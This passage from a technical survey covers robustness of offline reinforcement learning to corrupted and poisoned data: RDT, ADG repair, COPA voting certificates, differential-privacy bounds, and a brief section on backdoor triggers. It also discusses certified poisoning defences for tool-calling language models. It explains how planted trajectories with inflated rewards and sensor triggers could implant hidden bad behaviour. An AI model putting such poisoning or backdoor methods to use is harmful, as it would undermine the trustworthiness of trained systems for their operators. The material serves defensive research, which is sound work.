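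Giving up the Q function can make it harder to combine the good parts of different trajectories. Suppose one trajectory starts well and ends in a fall, while another starts badly, passes through the same posture and ends well. Temporal-difference learning can combine the good start with the good ending because it uses the value of the shared posture when evaluating both trajectories. Researchers call this trajectory stitching. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that sequence models may fail at it because they imitate trajectories as recorded. They are also sensitive to the choice of target return.

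### Why supervised training on histories resists corruption

Decision Transformer is trained to predict recorded actions, not its own estimates, so a false state can't start the chain of errors that dynamics corruption causes in a Q function. The false state is only a wrong input in the few windows that include it.

False rewards spread further, since each one changes the return-to-go of every earlier step in its trajectory. But sums are fairly resistant to random errors. Suppose the standard random attack replaces 30 per cent of the rewards in a 1,000-step trajectory that earned 3,000. The intact rewards still add up to about 2,100, and the 300 random ones add an error with a standard deviation of 300. A trajectory that earned 1,000 would total about 700 after the same attack, with a similar error, so the network can still tell the two apart. With only 100 steps left, the totals would be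 about 210 and 70, each with an error of about 95, so they would be much harder to tell apart.

The history also gives the network a second source of information about the present. With 20 steps of history and 30 per cent of the states corrupted, an average of 14 states are correct. Behaviour cloning uses only the current state, so it has no other input when that state is corrupted.

Xu and colleagues varied these components on corrupted data. In Kitchen, longer histories helped and the return-to-go mattered little, probably because rewards there are rare. For the MuJoCo robots, the opposite was true. More transformer layers helped in both groups. They also gave RIQL's policy the same transformer while leaving its Q functions unchanged, and RIQL's scores rose considerably, especially on Adroit. Some of the advantage of sequence models therefore comes from the network and its access to history,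 rather than from the absence of a Q function.

Decision Transformer has no protection against false labels. It fits every recorded action by squared error, so adversarial changes to the actions pull its policy towards bad behaviour.

### The three parts of the Robust Decision Transformer

Xu and colleagues' Robust Decision Transformer (RDT) predicts rewards as well as actions. It also adds three protections, one for the inputs, one for the labels and one that edits the dataset.

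Embedding dropout protects the inputs by keeping the network from relying on any single feature. During training it sets randomly chosen entries of each embedding $h$ to zero:

$$\tilde h = m \odot h, \qquad m_i = 0 \text{ with probability } p, \text{ otherwise } 1.$$

The main experiments use $p = 0.1$ or $0.2$. Dropout rates of 0.5 or more reduced performance. Dropping whole states, or coordinates of the raw state, worked less well, because a corrupted trajectory has little information to spare.

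Gaussian weighting protects against false labels. If $\delta$ is the distance between the predicted and the recorded action, the record's squared error receives the weight

$$w = e^{-\beta\,\delta^2}.$$

Rewards receive weights of the same form. With $\beta = 1$, an error of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.99, an error of 1 gives 0.37 and an error of 2 gives 0.02. A record's influence on the network is proportional to its weight times its error, which is about 0.10, 0.37 and 0.04 for these three records. The Huber loss in RIQL caps an outlier's influence, whereas these weights reduce it almost to zero. Training treats each weight as a fixed number, so the network can't reduce its loss by making its errors larger.

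Iterative correction goes further and overwrites records. Throughout training, RDT tracks the mean $\mu_\delta$ and standard deviation $\sigma_\delta$ of the prediction errors. It treats an entry as corrupted if

$$z = \frac{\delta - \mu_\delta}{\sigma_\delta} > \zeta\,\sigma_\delta,$$

with $\zeta$ at 5 or 6, and permanently replaces it with the network's prediction. After correcting a reward, it recalculates the returns-to-go.

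The extra $\sigma_\delta$ on the right changes the cut-off. If the mean error is 0.1, the standard deviation 0.2 and $\zeta = 5$, the rule replaces actions with an error above 0.3. Without the extra factor, the cut-off would be 1.1, five standard deviations above the mean. In any dataset, at most one record in 26 can be that far above the mean, so at a corruption rate of 30 per cent a single pass would miss most of the corruption. The factor also makes the rule depend on the units of the actions and rewards.

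Early in training, the network's errors are a poor guide to which records are false, so Xu and colleagues start the correction at the 50th of 100 passes. By then, in a test with false actions, 80 to 90 per cent of the actions the rule flagged were corrupted. The rest were correct actions that it would overwrite. The average squared difference between the corrected and the true actions still fell close to zero, so most of the wrong replacements were probably close to the true actions.

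RDT's correction step relies on knowing which part of the data is corrupted, which a practitioner may not know. Xu and colleagues corrected actions only in tests with corrupted actions, and rewards only in tests with corrupted rewards. When the states were corrupted, RDT corrected nothing. They tried predicting and correcting states too, but performance fell. A Kitchen state has 60 coordinates, compared with 9 for an action, and predicting the next state requires learning the environment's dynamics from corrupted data.

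In the ablation, each of the three parts improved a Decision Transformer that also predicts rewards, and Gaussian weighting usually helped most. It helped less when added to behaviour cloning, which uses a simpler network, raising the average score under random corruption only from 31.1 to 33.7. A policy that sees one state at a time may be too inaccurate for its errors to identify the false labels.

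### Results on small and large datasets

The main comparison covers nine tasks: the three MuJoCo robots and three Adroit tasks, all with the reduced datasets, and three Kitchen datasets. Each test corrupts one element of the data, at the standard rate and scale. The table gives average normalised scores.

| Corruption | False element | Behaviour cloning | RIQL | Decision Transformer | RDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
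| Random | State | 27.7 | 25.4 | 46.0 | 53.6 |
| Random | Action | 26.6 | 28.0 | 38.5 | 56.3 |
| Random | Reward | 38.9 | 34.7 | 50.9 | 63.5 |
| Random | Average | 31.1 | 29.3 | 45.1 | 57.8 |
| Adversarial | State | 31.2 | 32.0 | 48.4 | 56.0 |
| Adversarial | Action | 6.3 | 19.2 | 22.1 | 45.3 |
| Adversarial | Reward | 38.9 | 39.2 | 54.7 | 61.5 |
| Adversarial | Average | 25.5 | 30.1 | 41.7 | 54.3 |

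Behaviour cloning ignores rewards, so 38.9 is also its score on clean data. RDT scored higher than that in every row, even with nearly a third of the records altered. CQL and UWMSG averaged below 5 under both kinds of corruption. RDT's protections raised the score most against adversarial actions, doubling Decision Transformer's result.

The overall averages combine very different results across task groups. Under random corruption, RDT averaged 98 on Adroit but only 28 on the MuJoCo robots. The Adroit data come from experts, which suits any method that copies recorded actions. On halfcheetah, CQL beat RDT when the states or rewards were corrupted.

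With the full medium-replay datasets for the three robots, RDT's lead over RIQL shrank to 53.3 against 47.0, and Decision Transformer averaged 48.9.

| False element (random corruption) | Behaviour cloning | RIQL | Decision Transformer | RDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 26.2 | 22.7 | 42.1 | 46.9 |
| Action | 25.0 | 57.8 | 52.4 | 54.0 |
| Reward | 28.7 | 60.4 | 52.3 | 59.0 |

RDT's remaining lead comes entirely from the state attack, which is harder on RIQL in this version of the protocol because it also corrupts next states.

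Xu and colleagues add that RIQL may have needed more training on the full datasets than they gave it. The original RIQL experiments support this, since RIQL scored above 70 on the same datasets with either random actions or random rewards. However, Yang, Zhong and colleagues had tuned its settings for each attack. A robust Q function may well be the better choice when data is plentiful and the states are uncorrupted.

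RDT also did best on average on other small datasets of about 20,000 transitions. On expert data for the three robots, it averaged 44.1, compared with 32.3 for Decision Transformer and 27.6 for RIQL. In a simulated trading task, its average reward was 434, compared with 362 to 373 for the other three methods. Training RDT on the full walker2d dataset took 1.28 hours, about the same as Decision Transformer and less than a third of RIQL's 4.14 hours.

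### Why deleting false records is not enough

*ADG* found that removing exactly the corrupted parts of a dataset did not fully restore performance, particularly with only 10 per cent of the data. It tested CQL, IQL, RIQL, Decision Transformer and RDT on the three MuJoCo robots, after adding random noise to 30 per cent of the states. The sequence models failed completely on the trajectories left incomplete by the removal.

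Simple arithmetic accounts for much of this. A transition needs both its state and its next state, so if 30 per cent of the states are missing, only $0.7^2$, or 49 per cent, of the transitions remain complete. A sequence model with a 20-step history needs 20 consecutive states, and only $0.7^{20}$ of these windows, about one in 1,250, remain complete.

Ambient Diffusion-Guided Dataset Recovery tries to restore the corrupted records. Like DMBP, it uses diffusion models, but it has to use the corrupted dataset alone to learn which examples are clean.

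### How ADG restores a dataset

ADG first trains a detector on the whole dataset. The detector looks at windows of 11 consecutive steps, which contain either the states alone or the states, actions and rewards together. Its training relies on the fact that added noise hides smaller errors. Let $\bar\alpha_k$ be the share of the original signal's variance that remains at noise level $k$, and $\iota$ the size of an error already in the data. If both are Gaussian, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between clean and corrupted data, per coordinate, is

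$$\frac{1}{2}\Big[\log f_k + \frac{1}{f_k} - 1\Big], \qquad f_k = 1 + \frac{\iota^2\,\bar\alpha_k}{1-\bar\alpha_k}.$$

The standard protocol's uniform noise has a variance of 1/3. With $\iota^2 = 1/3$, the divergence between clean and corrupted records is 0.32 at $\bar\alpha_k = 0.9$ and only 0.02 at $\bar\alpha_k = 0.5$, so beyond a certain level of diffusion noise the two look nearly the same.

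ADG sets this level, $k_a$, to 30 out of 100. It adds that much noise to every window $\tau$, whether clean or not, and trains a network $\epsilon_\theta$ to undo only the noise added beyond that point:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\lVert \sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_{k_a}}{\bar\alpha_k}}\;\tau^k - \frac{\bar\alpha_{k_a}-\bar\alpha_k}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{k_a}\,\bar\alpha_k\,(1-\bar\alpha_k)}}\;\epsilon_\theta(\tau^k,k) - \tau^{k_a} \Big\rVert^2, \qquad k > k_a.$$

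The first two terms together are the network's reconstruction of the less noisy window $\tau^{k_a}$. The network that minimises this loss predicts all the noise in $\tau^k$, including the part below $k_a$, even though it never trains on a clean window. The proof requires every window to contain the same level of Gaussian noise. To extend it to partly corrupted data, *ADG* assumes that learning still works when the mismatch is small enough. Adversarial changes are not Gaussian, so the proof does not cover them.

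In the second stage, the detector estimates the noise in each original window. The middle step's score is the squared size of the noise predicted for that step, which should be close to zero if the record is clean. ADG rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 and treats records that score above 0.2 as corrupted.

The third stage trains a separate, ordinary diffusion model on the records that passed. A mask removes the flagged steps from the loss, so the model doesn't learn to reproduce them. ADG then uses this model to denoise each window with a flagged step in the middle, and writes the restored step into the dataset. Any offline learner can train on the repaired dataset. The whole procedure took 0.78 hours on walker2d.

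The threshold of 0.2 is a compromise, because a higher one leaves more false records in the data and in the second model's training set, while a lower one sends correct records through unnecessary repair and can leave too few for training. Using a single network for detection and repair gave worse results than using two. Both were much worse when the models saw only one step without the surrounding ones, and improved until the window reached about seven steps.

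### How well repair works

The table gives average scores without and with repair. *ADG* adds the full MuJoCo datasets to the nine small ones, so these averages cover twelve tasks and are not comparable with those in the RDT table. "All" means that the states, actions and rewards of the same records are false.

| Learner | Random, states | Random, all | Adversarial, states | Adversarial, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
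| CQL | 10.6 → 15.4 | 0.9 → 10.2 | 12.2 → 14.0 | 0.8 → 9.5 |
| IQL | 24.9 → 37.4 | 19.0 → 34.0 | 32.2 → 37.9 | 33.6 → 42.0 |
| RIQL | 24.7 → 40.2 | 22.9 → 37.0 | 31.1 → 39.4 | 27.5 → 39.4 |
| Decision Transformer | 45.0 → 58.3 | 32.7 → 41.0 | 46.2 → 60.4 | 47.8 → 54.1 |
| RDT | 51.9 → 57.8 | 51.8 → 55.7 | 51.3 → 57.6 | 41.7 → 49.3 |

Repairing the dataset raised every average. Ordinary IQL on repaired data beat RIQL on corrupted data in all four columns. When only the states were corrupted, Decision Transformer did slightly better than RDT on the same repaired data, so RDT's protections seem to add little once the states are repaired.

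*ADG* also states that Decision Transformer with repair outperforms RDT without repair in nearly all scenarios. But in its own results for random corruption of all three elements, RDT without repair averaged 51.8, compared with 41.0 for Decision Transformer with repair, and scored higher in nine of the twelve tasks.

Repair also worked better than deletion for IQL and RIQL, which don't need unbroken sequences. In one test, the researchers deleted the records that the detector had flagged, then any corrupted ones it had missed, but the repaired dataset still gave better results. This may be partly because the deleted records included some correct ones that the detector had wrongly flagged.

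The share of the damage that repair undoes varies. In a test that set 30 per cent of the actions to zero, repair recovered about 78 per cent of the lost score on the halfcheetah and 46 per cent on the hopper. The halfcheetah's score rose from 3.8 to 31.3, compared with 38.9 on clean data, while the hopper's rose from 14.0 to 45.5, compared with 81.8 on clean data.

Repair sometimes lowered scores. With adversarial states, RDT's score on Adroit's hammer task dropped from 116.6 to 93.4. On a small walker2d dataset with Gaussian noise in the states, IQL's score fell from 15.3 to 6.7. Each score is an average of only four runs, so chance may explain some of these drops.

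### Repair before training and cleaning during use

ADG and DMBP both use diffusion to remove errors from states. DMBP has to clean each observation before the agent can act, so it can use only what has been observed so far. ADG works on a finished recording, so it can use the five steps after a suspect record as well as the five before it. If the hopper is upright one step before and one step after, a reading that shows it lying down is almost certainly false. ADG also runs only once and does not slow down the deployed agent.

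A bad estimate from DMBP affects the current action and perhaps the next few, while a bad repair by ADG stays in the dataset and affects the policy trained on it for as long as that policy is used. ADG offers no protection if a sensor fails after deployment, so a system may need both methods. DMBP could be trained on a dataset repaired by ADG, though *ADG* does not test this combination.

### When repair goes wrong

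RDT and ADG look for records that are hard to predict from the rest of the data, so they can miss errors that are easy to predict. If a miscalibrated sensor shifts its readings for a whole episode, the 11 steps in a window are still consistent with one another and look like a slightly different posture. The independent errors in the standard protocol are easier to find because each one stands out from the neighbouring steps.

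An attacker can exploit the same weakness by running a real robot badly and adding the recording to the dataset. Every state and action in the recording then follows naturally from the last. If the attacker also raises the recorded rewards, a Decision Transformer could learn to associate the bad behaviour with the highest returns, and an operator who sets a high target return would trigger it. Neither Xu and colleagues nor *ADG* tested planted trajectories.

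The opposite error is to alter data that are unusual but accurate. A rare recovery from a stumble is hard to predict and may look like noise. Replacing it with ordinary walking would do the same kind of damage as the poisoning attack of Zhou, Man and colleagues. Genuine rewards are also at risk, because in a task that gives a reward only when the agent reaches the goal, the few rewards may be the largest outliers. *ADG* lists sparse rewards and abrupt changes in the dynamics among its limitations, because a short window can miss connections over longer periods.

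False alarms matter more when corruption is rare. If RDT's rule found every false action in its test and 85 per cent of its replacements were justified, then at a corruption rate of 30 per cent it would also have replaced about 7.6 per cent of the correct actions. With the same error rates and only 1 per cent of the data corrupted, 88 per cent of all replacements would overwrite correct actions. RDT's threshold adapts to the spread of the errors, which should reduce false alarms, but the example shows why a user should not routinely run a repair method on data that may be nearly clean.

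### Newer ways to use imperfect data

Several methods from 2026 offer alternatives to deleting or overwriting imperfect robot demonstrations. They mostly address poor or mismatched behaviour, not falsified records.

The work most similar to ADG is *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (Wei, Pfaff and colleagues, 2026). Giannis Daras co-wrote both this paper and the theoretical result that ADG extends. The policy generates a sequence of actions by removing noise in stages. It determines the overall plan at high noise levels and the fine movements at low ones. The training algorithm uses poor data only at the noise levels where it resembles good data, and leaves the records unchanged.

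In a maze task, Wei and colleagues used 50 smooth trajectories and 5,000 jerky ones. A policy trained only on the smooth set reached the goal in 57.5 per cent of trials. Adding the jerky set in the usual way raised this to 99.4 per cent but made the motion twice as rough. Using the jerky set only at high noise levels gave 99.5 per cent with smooth motion. In another task, 200 demonstrations showed a robot arm sorting blocks into the wrong bins, and 50 showed the correct sorting. When the wrong demonstrations were used only at low noise levels, to teach grasping, the policy sorted 93.3 per cent of the blocks correctly, compared with 61.0 per cent when it was trained on the correct demonstrations alone. The user has to say which data are good, and the method does not yet handle differences in the observations, so it cannot replace ADG when states are false.

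Posterior-Transition Reweighting (PTR), from Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting*, changes the weight of each record, as RDT does, but judges an action by what happened next. A scoring network sees the situation and the recorded action, and tries to pick the true later observation out of a pool that also contains observations from other records. The score is

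$$T = \log \frac{\hat p(\text{true outcome})}{1/n},$$

where $n$ is the size of the pool. With 100 candidates, a probability of 0.5 for the true outcome gives a score of 3.9, and a blind guess gives 0. Records with higher scores count more in training, within fixed limits. This could expose a false action, because the recorded outcome would not match it. It would not expose a planted recording of a real robot, whose outcomes do follow from its actions.

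Practical data collection relies on simpler checks as well. *AXIS* (2026) describes a system in which people control robots through a web browser. The system rejects recordings with missing fields, invalid numbers, physically implausible jumps between states, or failed tasks, and smooths borderline ones. Such rules need no trained model, so corrupted data can't skew them, but they miss any error that no rule covers.

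A repair method can also use a standard from outside the dataset. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Temporal Behavior Tree-Guided Trajectory Repair* (2026) repairs demonstrations using a formal description of the task and an approximate model of the robot's motion. It then uses the repaired demonstrations to provide extra rewards for reinforcement learning. In navigation tasks, the resulting agents matched or beat agents trained with rewards designed by experts, and hit fewer obstacles. False records in the dataset can't change this standard, but someone has to write the task description, and a trajectory with wrong sensor readings can still satisfy it.

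## Certificates against poisoned training data

A certificate is a proved bound on how much a given number of false records, whatever they contain, can change the trained agent's behaviour. Repair methods can miss planted trajectories, but a certificate's bound holds even if nobody finds them.

### Splitting the data and voting

The best-known certificate for offline reinforcement learning comes from Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*. It adapts a method for image classifiers by Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. (This is Alexander Levine, not the Levine of the survey on offline learning.) COPA has three steps:

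1. A hash function, which is a fixed rule that turns any trajectory into a number, assigns each trajectory to one of $u$ parts. For video games, COPA adds up all the pixel values in the trajectory and takes the remainder after division by $u$.
2. An ordinary offline learner trains a separate policy on each part.
3. In use, each policy votes for an action in the current state. The agent takes the action with the most votes, and a fixed order of the actions settles ties.

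Suppose 50 policies vote 35 to 15 for braking over accelerating. If an attacker had added one trajectory to the dataset, it would have entered only one part and could have changed only one vote. A changed vote makes the count 34 to 16, so the margin shrinks by two. Nine added trajectories can bring the count to 26 to 24, and the agent still brakes. Ten can produce a tie at 25. In general, an action $a$ with $n_a$ votes is safe against

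$$K = \left\lfloor \frac{n_a - \max_{a' \neq a}\big(n_{a'} + \mathbf{1}[a' < a]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

changes, where $\mathbf{1}[a' < a]$ is 1 if $a'$ wins ties against $a$ and 0 otherwise. In the example, $K$ is 10 if braking wins ties and 9 if accelerating does.

The proof assumes that one false trajectory gives the attacker full control of a policy's vote, so it doesn't require a theory of how neural networks learn.

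Adding or removing a trajectory counts as one change, but altering one counts as two. Altering a trajectory can change its hash, so one part may lose the original while another gains the altered version. A threshold of ten therefore covers only five altered trajectories.

The hash must depend only on the trajectory. If trajectories were assigned to parts by their order in the file, one insertion could shift every later trajectory into a different part. Levine and Feizi also sort the records within each part and fix the random seeds, so that a policy changes only if its data change.

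The bound also applies if the dataset is already poisoned. Suppose someone has added five false trajectories. Removing them would give the clean dataset, so in any state where $K$ is at least 5, an agent trained on the clean data would choose the same action. The user needs to judge how many trajectories could be false, but does not need to know which ones. The action can still be bad, because an agent can also learn poor behaviour from genuine data.

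### Where the protection comes from

The protection comes from how COPA divided the training data, even though the policies vote at test time. If an engineer instead trained 50 policies on the full dataset with different random seeds, a single false trajectory would be in every policy's training data and could change every vote. The same 35 to 15 vote would then give no guarantee against poisoning.

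The certificate also does not cover a sensor that fails after deployment, because all 50 policies receive the same false observation. It does extend to backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this kind of voting protects against them as long as the attacker has to poison training data for the trigger to work.

COPA is suited to a small number of false trajectories. The standard corruption protocol spreads its errors so widely that every part of the data and almost every long trajectory contain some. Voting might still average out some of the errors, but the certificate no longer applies.

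### Voting over several time steps

In states where the policies disagree more, a few changed votes can decide the action. Wu and colleagues call these bottleneck states. Their example comes from Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball towards a wall of bricks. The bottleneck occurs when the ball nears the paddle.

COPA can strengthen the vote at such moments by adding up the votes from the last few states. This fixed-window rule assumes that the best action rarely changes from one step to the next. A variable-window rule instead picks, at each step, the window with the largest average margin.

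Wu and colleagues illustrate the rules with six policies and two actions. In the current state the vote is tied at three each, and the first action wins the tie. One changed vote would reverse the choice, so the single-step threshold is 0. Over the last seven states, the first action has 36 votes and the second has 6. An attacker who controls one policy can move at most seven votes, cutting the margin of 30 by up to 14. An attacker who controls two policies can narrow the count to 22 against 20, but needs a third to reverse the choice, so the fixed-window threshold is 2.

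With the variable window, the threshold is only 1. An attacker who controls two policies can make the vote in the current state 5 to 1 for the second action. That state alone then has the largest average margin, so the rule uses only that state's votes.

### A lower bound on the total reward

COPA also computes a lower bound on the total reward, because certifying one action does not show how much reward the agent will earn if other actions change. It starts from a fixed state in a game without randomness and finds every action that $K$ changes to the dataset could produce. It follows each action to the next state, repeats the process and takes the lowest total reward among the resulting episodes.

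For the single-step vote, an action $a$ is possible if

$$\sum_{a'} \max\big(n_{a'} - n_a - K + \mathbf{1}[a' < a],\, 0\big) \le K.$$

Suppose three actions have 24, 23 and 3 votes, and earlier actions win ties. An attacker can make the second action win by changing one vote. Making the third win takes 15 changes, because the attacker must bring both of the others below it.

Finding the exact set of possible actions under the fixed-window rule is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. COPA uses a larger set instead, so its bound is valid but may be lower than necessary.

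The number of possible episodes can grow exponentially with their length, so Wu and colleagues certified only 400 steps of Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, and 75 steps of Breakout. With 50 policies and the single-step vote, the agent earned only 4 points in Freeway and 2 in Breakout over these short runs, even without poisoning. In Highway, a driving simulator, they could certify the full 30-step episode.

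### How much COPA certifies

The table shows results for DQN, a standard Q-learning method for games, with 50 parts. The score is the average reward without poisoning. The certified amount is the number of changes that leave the action the same, averaged over time steps.

| Game | One policy, all data: score | Single-step vote: score | Single-step vote: certified | Fixed window: score | Fixed window: certified | Variable window: score | Variable window: certified |
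|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12.0 | 11.0 | 16.8 | 11.7 | 17.2 | 11.9 | 16.9 |
| Breakout | 97.6 | 60.3 | 2.1 | 15.0 | 1.9 | 45.0 | 1.6 |
| Highway | 28.9 | 29.1 | 7.2 | 13.4 | 6.3 | 22.5 | 6.3 |

In Freeway the best action is nearly always to move forward, so the policies usually agree and older votes remain relevant. Breakout and Highway require frequent changes of action, and there the longer windows sharply reduced the scores and also lowered the certified amounts. The single-step vote seems the better default unless the task is known to change slowly. Its loss of score in Breakout is uncertain, because the scores of the policy trained on all the data had a standard deviation of 117 over 20 runs.

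With 30 parts instead of 50, the single-step vote certified an average of 9.9 changes in Freeway, 1.1 in Breakout and 4.4 in Highway. The number of parts also limits how many changes a vote can withstand. Even a unanimous vote of 50 policies can withstand at most 25, which is about 0.02 per cent of the 121,892 trajectories in the Freeway dataset and 0.01 per cent of the 209,049 in the Breakout dataset.

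### The cost of splitting the data

Splitting the data into more parts raises the limit on how much poisoning can be certified against, but leaves less data for each policy. With 50 parts, a Freeway policy learns from about 2,400 trajectories. The same split of the smallest Kitchen dataset would leave each policy only about 74 transitions.

Training also takes longer. In the two Atari games, Freeway and Breakout, Wu and colleagues gave each policy as many training updates as the single policy trained on all the data, so 50 policies needed 50 times the training computation. After training, a Freeway episode took 79 seconds to run with the variable-window vote and 2.5 seconds with one policy.

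In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose that if the most efficient learner needs $n$ clean samples for an accurate prediction, no defence can withstand more than about $N/n$ poisoned samples in a dataset of $N$. They prove this for several classification problems, but not for reinforcement learning. If the conjecture is true, partition voting with the most efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

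The main way to certify against more poisoning would then be to find learners that need less data. In image classification, Wang and colleagues doubled the certified amount of poisoning on one dataset and tripled it on another by changing only how they augmented the training images. Similarly, if 240 trajectories were enough to learn Freeway, COPA could split the data into about 500 parts and certify against up to 250 changes.

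### Limiting influence with differential privacy

*Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) obtains certificates without splitting the data. It uses differential privacy, a technique for preventing trained models from revealing personal records. *Differentially Private Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) informally defines differential privacy for trajectories as the requirement that adding or removing one trajectory must not significantly affect the distribution of the learned policy. This requirement also limits the influence of a poisoned trajectory.

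In the standard version, a randomised training algorithm $\mathcal{M}$ must satisfy

$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{M}(\tilde D) \in S] + \delta$$

for every set $S$ of policies and every pair of datasets $D$ and $\tilde D$ that differ by no more than the permitted number of changes. Small values of $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ mean that the changes have little effect.

The algorithm trains on small random samples of the data. It clips each gradient to a maximum length $C$, which limits how much a record can influence the update. It then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$, which hides most of the remaining influence. To protect against whole false trajectories, it computes and clips one update for each sampled trajectory. The defence is "multi-level" because it can certify robustness to a number of changed transitions or a number of changed trajectories,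 although each certificate needs its own training method.

If total reward lies between 0 and $b$, the expected return $J$ after poisoning satisfies

$$J(\tilde\pi) \ge e^{-\epsilon}\big(J(\pi) - b\,\delta\big).$$

For example, with $b = 100$, a clean return of 80, $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the poisoned return is at least 0.607 × 79, or about 48. Allowing more changes raises $\epsilon$ and lowers the bound.

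Liu and colleagues get their best results from Rényi differential privacy, which more tightly bounds the information that leaks over many training updates. On Freeway with DQN and $\sigma = 2$, it certified robustness to an average of 58.7 changed trajectories, compared with 0.7 for standard differential privacy.

To certify an action, the method trains 50 policies with different random noise and counts their votes. Each policy can learn from the whole dataset, so one false trajectory may affect them all. The protection comes from the clipping and noise, while the vote only estimates how likely the training algorithm is to produce a policy that prefers each action. Suppose the most popular action has a probability of at least 0.8 and any other at most 0.2. With $\delta = 0$, the choice is safe if $0.8\,e^{-\epsilon} > 0.2\,e^{\epsilon}$, so $\epsilon$ must be below 0.69.

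These certificates hold with a stated confidence, 99.9 per cent in the experiments, whereas COPA's hold with certainty. The number of policies also limits how strong they can be. In a game with three actions, a unanimous vote of 50 policies shows only that the chosen action's probability is at least about 0.85.

The reward bound covers whole episodes, random environments and continuous actions such as joint torques, none of which COPA's search can handle. But the user must choose the noise level, clipping limit, sampling rate and number of policies, and needs a clean environment to estimate $J(\pi)$. Liu and colleagues ran 500 trial episodes, ten for each policy. The statistical correction for 500 independent results is about 9 per cent of $b$. Episodes played by the same policy are not fully independent, so this correction may be too small.

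### How the two methods compare

Liu and colleagues compared their method with COPA's single-step vote on their own datasets, using 50 parts. The table gives the results for DQN and changed trajectories.

| Game | Method | Score without poisoning | Average certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | No defence | 20.1 | – |
| Freeway | Privacy, $\sigma = 1$ | 16.9 | 32.6 |
| Freeway | Privacy, $\sigma = 2$ | 16.6 | 58.7 |
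| Freeway | Privacy, $\sigma = 3$ | 16.0 | 102.4 |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Breakout | No defence | 385.4 | – |
| Breakout | Privacy, $\sigma = 1$ | 366.6 | 3.2 |
| Breakout | Privacy, $\sigma = 1.5$ | 320.8 | 7.6 |
| Breakout | Privacy, $\sigma = 2$ | 268.4 | 16.9 |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 |

At similar scores, the privacy method certified nearly six times as many changes as COPA on Freeway, but only slightly more on Breakout. Its lead is larger if the attacker alters existing trajectories, because Liu and colleagues count each alteration as one change and COPA counts it as two. Noise can greatly reduce some learners' scores. For example, C51, which learns a distribution of returns, scored 389.3 on Breakout without noise and 102.7 at $\sigma = 2$.

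COPA's results here differ from those of Wu and colleagues, partly because the datasets are much smaller. The Freeway dataset contains 976 trajectories, so each COPA policy learned from about 20.

Dataset size also affects the main comparison that Liu and colleagues report. On Freeway, their method guarantees at least half of the original performance with 7.17 per cent of the trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008 per cent for COPA. These percentages correspond to 70 of 976 trajectories for their method and about 10 of the 121,892 in COPA's original dataset. The advantage is therefore about sevenfold in the number of trajectories, although it is about 900-fold in percentage terms. The equivalent numbers of trajectories for Breakout are about 75 and 16. Even these counts are not fully comparable, because COPA's reward bound covers only a short part of one game.

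On Freeway at $\sigma = 2$, the privacy method certified robustness against an average of 145.5 changes to individual transitions. The dataset has 2 million transitions, and the standard corruption protocol would alter 600,000 of them. RIQL and RDT can still learn something useful at that corruption rate, but they offer no guarantee.

### Certified and observed robustness

A certificate has to cover the worst possible attack, so agents usually do better than their certified bound. Liu and colleagues measured the difference on halfcheetah with $\sigma = 2$, a setting that lowered the average return on clean data from 96.5 to 87.0. They poisoned 200 or 400 of the 2,000 trajectories, replacing the rewards with random numbers or reversing their signs.

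| Poisoned trajectories | Certified lower bound | Return with random rewards | Return with reversed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48.8 | 79.7 | 68.5 |
| 20% | 23.2 | 75.9 | 61.0 |

The observed returns do not show how loose the bound is. Both attacks changed only rewards and followed a simple rule, while the certificate also covers false states and actions chosen to do the most harm. The worst return an attacker could cause lies between the certified and observed figures.

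### Later certificates

The multi-level defence appears to be the most recent certificate designed for offline reinforcement learning, but work on other kinds of model has continued. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) calculates an interval that contains every value poisoned training could give the model's parameters, and uses this interval, rather than a vote, to bound how far an attacker can succeed.

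*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) applies partition voting to language models that call external tools. Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a small model on each. For the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5 per cent of the data, to cause a different valid tool call. The vote selected the correct tool 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the model without fine-tuning.

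Each copy was fine-tuned on only 100 examples, which was probably enough because the model had already learned much before fine-tuning. This fits the idea that certificates can be stronger when learners need less data. But the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, and poison in the original training data would reach all 500 copies.

Running the copies one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per response, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel removes the delay but needs far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made responses about six times faster, but lowered the median certified amount to 163 examples and the accuracy to 54 per cent.

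Ghitu and Wicker also found that voting can help beyond the certified amount of poisoning. They trained 20 copies of a model on separate parts of a human preference dataset after an attack had altered 10 per cent of it, far more than 20 votes can certify. In the case where the attack had worked best against a single model, voting reduced the attack's success rate from 48.9 to 5.7 per cent.

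## Backdoors and the test-time defences that can work

A backdoor stays inactive until a chosen trigger appears in the agent's input, so a test-time defence can act on the trigger. The trigger could be a roadside sticker or an unusual combination of sensor readings. Without it, the agent performs normally and passes ordinary tests.

Nearly all of the performance lost to a backdoor is lost when the trigger appears in use. In *BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022), the best hopper agent trained on clean data earned 3,559. An IQL agent trained on poisoned data earned 3,570 without the trigger, so training on the false records did no measurable harm. With the trigger it earned 858, a drop of about 2,700.

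### How poisoned data creates a backdoor

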